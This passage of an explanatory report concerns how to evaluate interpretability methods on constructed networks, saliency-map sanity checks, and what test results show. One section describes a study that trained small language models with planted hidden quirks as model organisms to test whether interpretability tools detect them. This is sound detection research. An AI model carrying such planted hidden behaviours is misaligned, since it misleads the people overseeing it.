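The tests also measure different things. The toy test checks whether the autoencoder finds the directions that generated the data, while MIB checks whether a researcher can use its features to control one particular variable. An autoencoder could find genuine features and still do badly on MIB if the model spreads "country" over hundreds of them or doesn't have a separate variable for it. The variables in MIB are the researchers' hypotheses about trained models and may be wrong. No method did well on the carried digit in two-digit addition, and Mueller and colleagues say that the models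 may not have such a variable.

The intervention also puts autoencoders at a disadvantage. They never reconstruct an activation perfectly, and MIB adds the reconstruction error from the original input back in after the swap. If this error contains traces of the original city, they counteract the swap. Swapping plain neurons leaves no such error. The result is therefore good evidence that these autoencoders were not the best tool for controlling known variables, but weaker evidence that the features they found were not real.

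## What passing or failing such a test shows

Scores on known circuits predict results on language models only loosely, but a researcher with a new method often has little else to go on. Lindner and colleagues advise treating a test on a compiled model as "a minimum bar". The argument behind this advice has three premises:

1. Constructed networks are simpler than trained ones and easier to interpret.
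2. A method that fails on an easy network will also fail on a harder one.
3. A method can pass on an easy network by exploiting whatever makes it easy.

If the first two are true, a failure rules a method out. If the first and third are true, a pass doesn't show that the method works on trained networks.

Lindner and colleagues argue for the first and third premises. They expect compiled models always to be simpler than real ones, and more likely to fit researchers' existing ideas about transformers. Gupta and colleagues assert the second premise. They describe INTERPBENCH as a "worst-case analysis" and write that methods that can't find accurate circuits in it "will not give faithful results in SOTA [state-of-the-art] language models". The term is confusing, because a worst-case analysis normally tests something under the hardest conditions, and these models are an easy case. Gupta and colleagues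 point out that the models are very small and have only one circuit each.

### Easy networks that make hard tests

The second premise assumes that a network that is easy for one method is easy for all of them. Lindner and colleagues themselves doubt this, because some methods might rely on features that only real models have. Gradient methods, for example, rely on graded attention, which Tracr's models lack.

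Gupta and colleagues' claim, as worded, also has a counterexample in MIB. Exact edge patching ranked the edges of a semi-synthetic IOI model worse than chance, yet it found the most faithful IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. This one case refutes their "will not", though it doesn't show that such cases are common.

It is still reasonable to count a failure on a constructed network against a method unless there is a specific reason to attribute the failure to the network.

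### Whether a failure counts

A researcher can check whether the network caused a method's failure by looking for the property responsible, changing only that property, and running the method again.

Suppose EAP with integrated gradients misses the edge that tells a compiled head where to attend, and the researcher suspects Tracr's steep attention. By default, Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100, which makes attention steep. The researcher can recompile with a factor of 10 and run the method again. The answers of `frac_prevs` on the earlier example sequence would still be right to within 0.01. When an ablation moves a head's attention away from the one position it selects, that position's attention weight would change by −0.99, and the method's ten-point estimate would also be −0.99. With the factor of 100, the estimate was −0.13 (the author's own arithmetic). If the method finds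 the edge with the lower factor, steep attention caused the failure.

It's also worth running a method known to be poor, because if it too starts to pass on the changed network, the change may only have made the test easier. The researcher also has to consider whether trained networks share the property that caused the failure. A failure caused by steep attention matters little for heads that spread their attention over many tokens, but more for heads that put nearly all of it on one.

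ACDC's scores with interchange interventions on compiled models stayed low even after Conmy and colleagues randomised the position encodings, so something else must also have been wrong. EAP's poor results on INTERPBENCH are ambiguous because Gupta and colleagues suspected small gradients were the cause but didn't rerun EAP with those gradients changed.

Other failures are conclusive without further experiments. The first attention layer of `frac_prevs` is idle, so a method that reports an influence from it is wrong, regardless of how trained networks behave.

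The procedure works for passes as well, as when a researcher rotates the residual stream to see whether a method still succeeds.

### How much a result should change the odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a method works on trained models once its test result is in. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that a new method has a 0.3 chance of working on trained models. Methods that work pass the test 95% of the time, and methods that don't work pass it 60% of the time, because the constructed network is easy. Out of 1,000 such methods, we would expect:

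| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on trained models | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Doesn't work on trained models | 420 | 280 | 700 |
| Total | 705 | 295 | 1,000 |

Of the 705 methods that pass, 285 work, so a pass raises the probability that a method works from 0.3 to 285/705, or about 0.40. A failure lowers it to 15/295, or about 0.05. A failure is therefore much more informative than a pass, consistent with the minimum-bar argument.

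But this depends on the two pass rates. Here are the results for other rates, with the same starting probability of 0.3:

| Pass rate if the method works | Pass rate if it doesn't | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

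The second row represents a test that is harder to pass by exploiting the network's simplicity, which is what semi-synthetic models are meant to provide. In the third row, one working method in five fails because of some peculiarity of the network, so a failure is much weaker evidence that a method doesn't work. If working methods pass only 60% of the time, the same rate as methods that don't work, the result provides no evidence either way. In the last row, a pass is evidence against the method. This can happen in practice, as ACDC with zero ablation scored perfectly on compiled models but barely better than guessing on IOI.

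Nobody knows the real rates. Estimating them would require testing many unrelated methods on both constructed and trained networks, and the methods in MIB are too few and too closely related.

Running more tests helps only if the tests are different. Two independent passes at the rates in the first row would raise the probability to about 0.52. But a method that passes one Tracr test by detecting which weights are zero will pass the next one the same way, so the second pass adds almost no evidence.

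### The precedent of saliency maps

Researchers studying image classifiers had a similar debate some years earlier. A saliency method takes an image and a classifier, and returns a map of the pixels that mattered for the classifier's answer. Nobody knows the correct map for a trained classifier, so Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, required only that the map change when the network changes. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. In the other, they trained the network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

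Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that doesn't involve a model. The researchers argued that such a method can't help debug a network, because debugging depends on what the network has learned. They intended the tests as a step towards stricter evaluation, not as a verdict on existing methods.

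In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) suspected that the choice of task had caused the failure. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object, so a map may highlight it even if the network's weights are random. The similarity of two maps is then not evidence for or against the method.

Yona and Greenfeld tested the same method on a different task. They added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images, then trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise what had been added. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second, and both maps differed from the random network's. The evidence is mostly example maps, but it shows that the earlier failure depended on the task. Plain gradients also passed the new version, so the test gave no reason to prefer either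 method. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the requirement may be "too weak a necessary condition" to be of much use.

The randomisation test can also err in both directions, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. It compares the maps from before and after randomisation with a similarity score, and a low score counts as a pass. One factor in the score is

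(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. A method that returned nothing but noise would therefore pass easily.

Accurate methods can also do badly on the randomisation test. Randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no layer above them can, so an accurate map leaves the grass blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on this test. It did much better when they blurred parts of the image and checked whether the regions the map marked as important were the ones that affected the classifier's answer.

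Researchers also adapt their methods to pass tests like these. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified existing methods so that their maps changed more under randomisation. That was a sensible response to the criticism, but a map that changes more isn't necessarily more accurate. If researchers revise their methods until they pass, methods that don't work will pass more often. If the pass rate of those methods rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in the Bayes example, a pass would raise the probability only from 0.30 to 0.31.

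*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes that no sanity check can establish whether a saliency method is valid independently of the task, because the method, the model and the task all affect the outcome. Tests of circuit discovery on constructed networks have the same limitation, because the result can depend as much on the kind of ablation as on the search algorithm.

### What constructed networks can establish

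*XAI-Units* (2025) uses handcrafted networks to test methods that score how much each input feature matters. Its title refers to unit tests in software engineering, which each check one small piece of a program. The benchmark is meant to provide a controlled environment, not to replicate real-world conditions. Constructed transformers are useful in the same way.

Testing on a compiled network can catch coding errors in an interpretability method. Tracr's `selector_width` works only if an attention head passes its result to the MLP layer directly after it. If a circuit discovery program mistakenly left out all edges from an attention layer to the next MLP layer, it would return an obviously broken circuit for a model that uses `selector_width`. On a language model, the same mistake might only lower the faithfulness score somewhat, and nobody would know what score to expect.

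Researchers can also use constructed networks to refute claims about a known mechanism. Lindner and colleagues suggest using them to examine probes, which researchers often train on the activations at some layer to test whether the model represents a feature there. In `frac_prevs`, a probe on the embeddings could detect whether a token is "x" before the first MLP layer has computed `is_x`. It could also recognise the token "c", which this program never needs to distinguish from "a" (both examples are this report's own). So a successful probe doesn't show that the model has computed a variable at that point, or that it uses the variable at all. One such case is enough to refute a general claim, even if the network is simple.

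In a constructed network, a researcher can change one property and measure how sensitive a method is to it. Examples of such changes are rotation, compression, a smaller attention factor and a duplicated head. This is hard to do by comparing two language models, because they usually differ in many ways.

### What they cannot establish

A pass on a small network doesn't show that a method can scale to a large one, where a search that takes minutes on the small network may be too slow to finish. It also doesn't show that the method can separate one task from the many others a language model handles.

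Unknown kinds of mechanism are a harder problem, because people can only build in mechanisms they have already thought of. Image researchers have studied something similar by planting false clues in training data. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) put all the birds in front of sky and all the dogs in front of a bamboo forest, then checked whether explanations showed that the classifier was using the background. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) also modified natural images, on the grounds that the false clues in ordinary data are by definition unknown. Lindner and colleagues point out that planting a clue gives only part of the model's explanation, whereas a compiled model comes with a complete one.

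In these experiments, the researcher knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the researcher doesn't know. They trained classifiers on medical scans and dog photographs in which one class always carried a planted signal: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as relying on the signal if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time.

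Methods that highlight pixels could detect the signal when the researchers knew what it was and could see it, as with the tag and the stripes, but the blur was harder to detect. When the researchers examined only images without the signal, as someone unaware of it might do, none of the methods gave a conclusive warning. The pixel-highlighting methods also pointed to the signal in classifiers that didn't use it.

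*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a way to score explanations when the signal is unknown, and argues that some of them may be effective. Even if they are, success with a known signal doesn't guarantee success with an unknown one. The same concern applies to a circuit discovery method tested only on circuits that people designed.

Usefulness also requires a separate test, because a constructed network can show whether a circuit is right but not whether knowing the circuit would help someone find a fault in a language model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 200 people to decide, with the help of explanations, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Among participants who hadn't been told about possible false signals, no explanation method helped to expose the faulty classifiers. Among those who had been told, the only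 method that helped was one that measures how much a classifier depends on a concept the user names, and it helped only when the signal was visible.

### What to report

A test result is much easier to interpret if the researcher reports four things with it. Here they are for Conmy and colleagues' tests of ACDC:

| What to report | ACDC |
|---|---|
| Which networks, and how people made them | Two small models compiled with Tracr |
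| Which ablation | Zero ablation and interchange interventions, with separate scores for each |
| Which properties they varied | The position encodings in the replacement inputs |
| What they tried on trained models | Recovering three circuits found by hand, with both kinds of ablation |

Testing an interpretability method on networks made in several different ways is better than testing it on many made in the same way. The best evidence for this comes from "model organisms", language models that researchers train to have some odd behaviour to test whether interpretability methods detect it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters. One was to mention submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training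 so that the quirk appeared about equally often whichever way it was trained.

The activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on models trained directly to have the quirk. It did so only 16.3% of the time on "student" models, which had learned the quirk from another model's answers, though the students showed the quirk about as often as their teachers. The ranking of training methods by how easily the quirk could be found also tended to change from one quirk to another. The models were small and the quirks harmless, so the exact figures may not carry over to more serious behaviours. Still, testing only one kind of model could have given a very different impression of the oracle.

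Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models that are built in many ways but show the behaviour equally strongly. For circuits, this would mean comparing networks that are equally accurate and equally confident, since a difference in confidence alone can change a gradient method's score.

Researchers should report which type of ablation they used for both the method and the answer key, because different types can give different results about which components matter, as they do in some INTERPBENCH models.

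When researchers list the properties they varied, they should include those that made no difference to the result, because these rule out explanations for a pass or a failure. They should also say whether they revised the method after seeing the results. If they did, the final score should come from constructed networks that they didn't use to make the revisions.

A report on a method should include its failures as well as its successes on trained models, and explain how the researcher judged them. A faithfulness score, agreement with a circuit found by hand, and success in helping someone find a fault are different kinds of evidence. If the method has never been run on a trained model, the report should state that, because readers could easily mistake a high score on a realistic-looking benchmark for evidence that it has.
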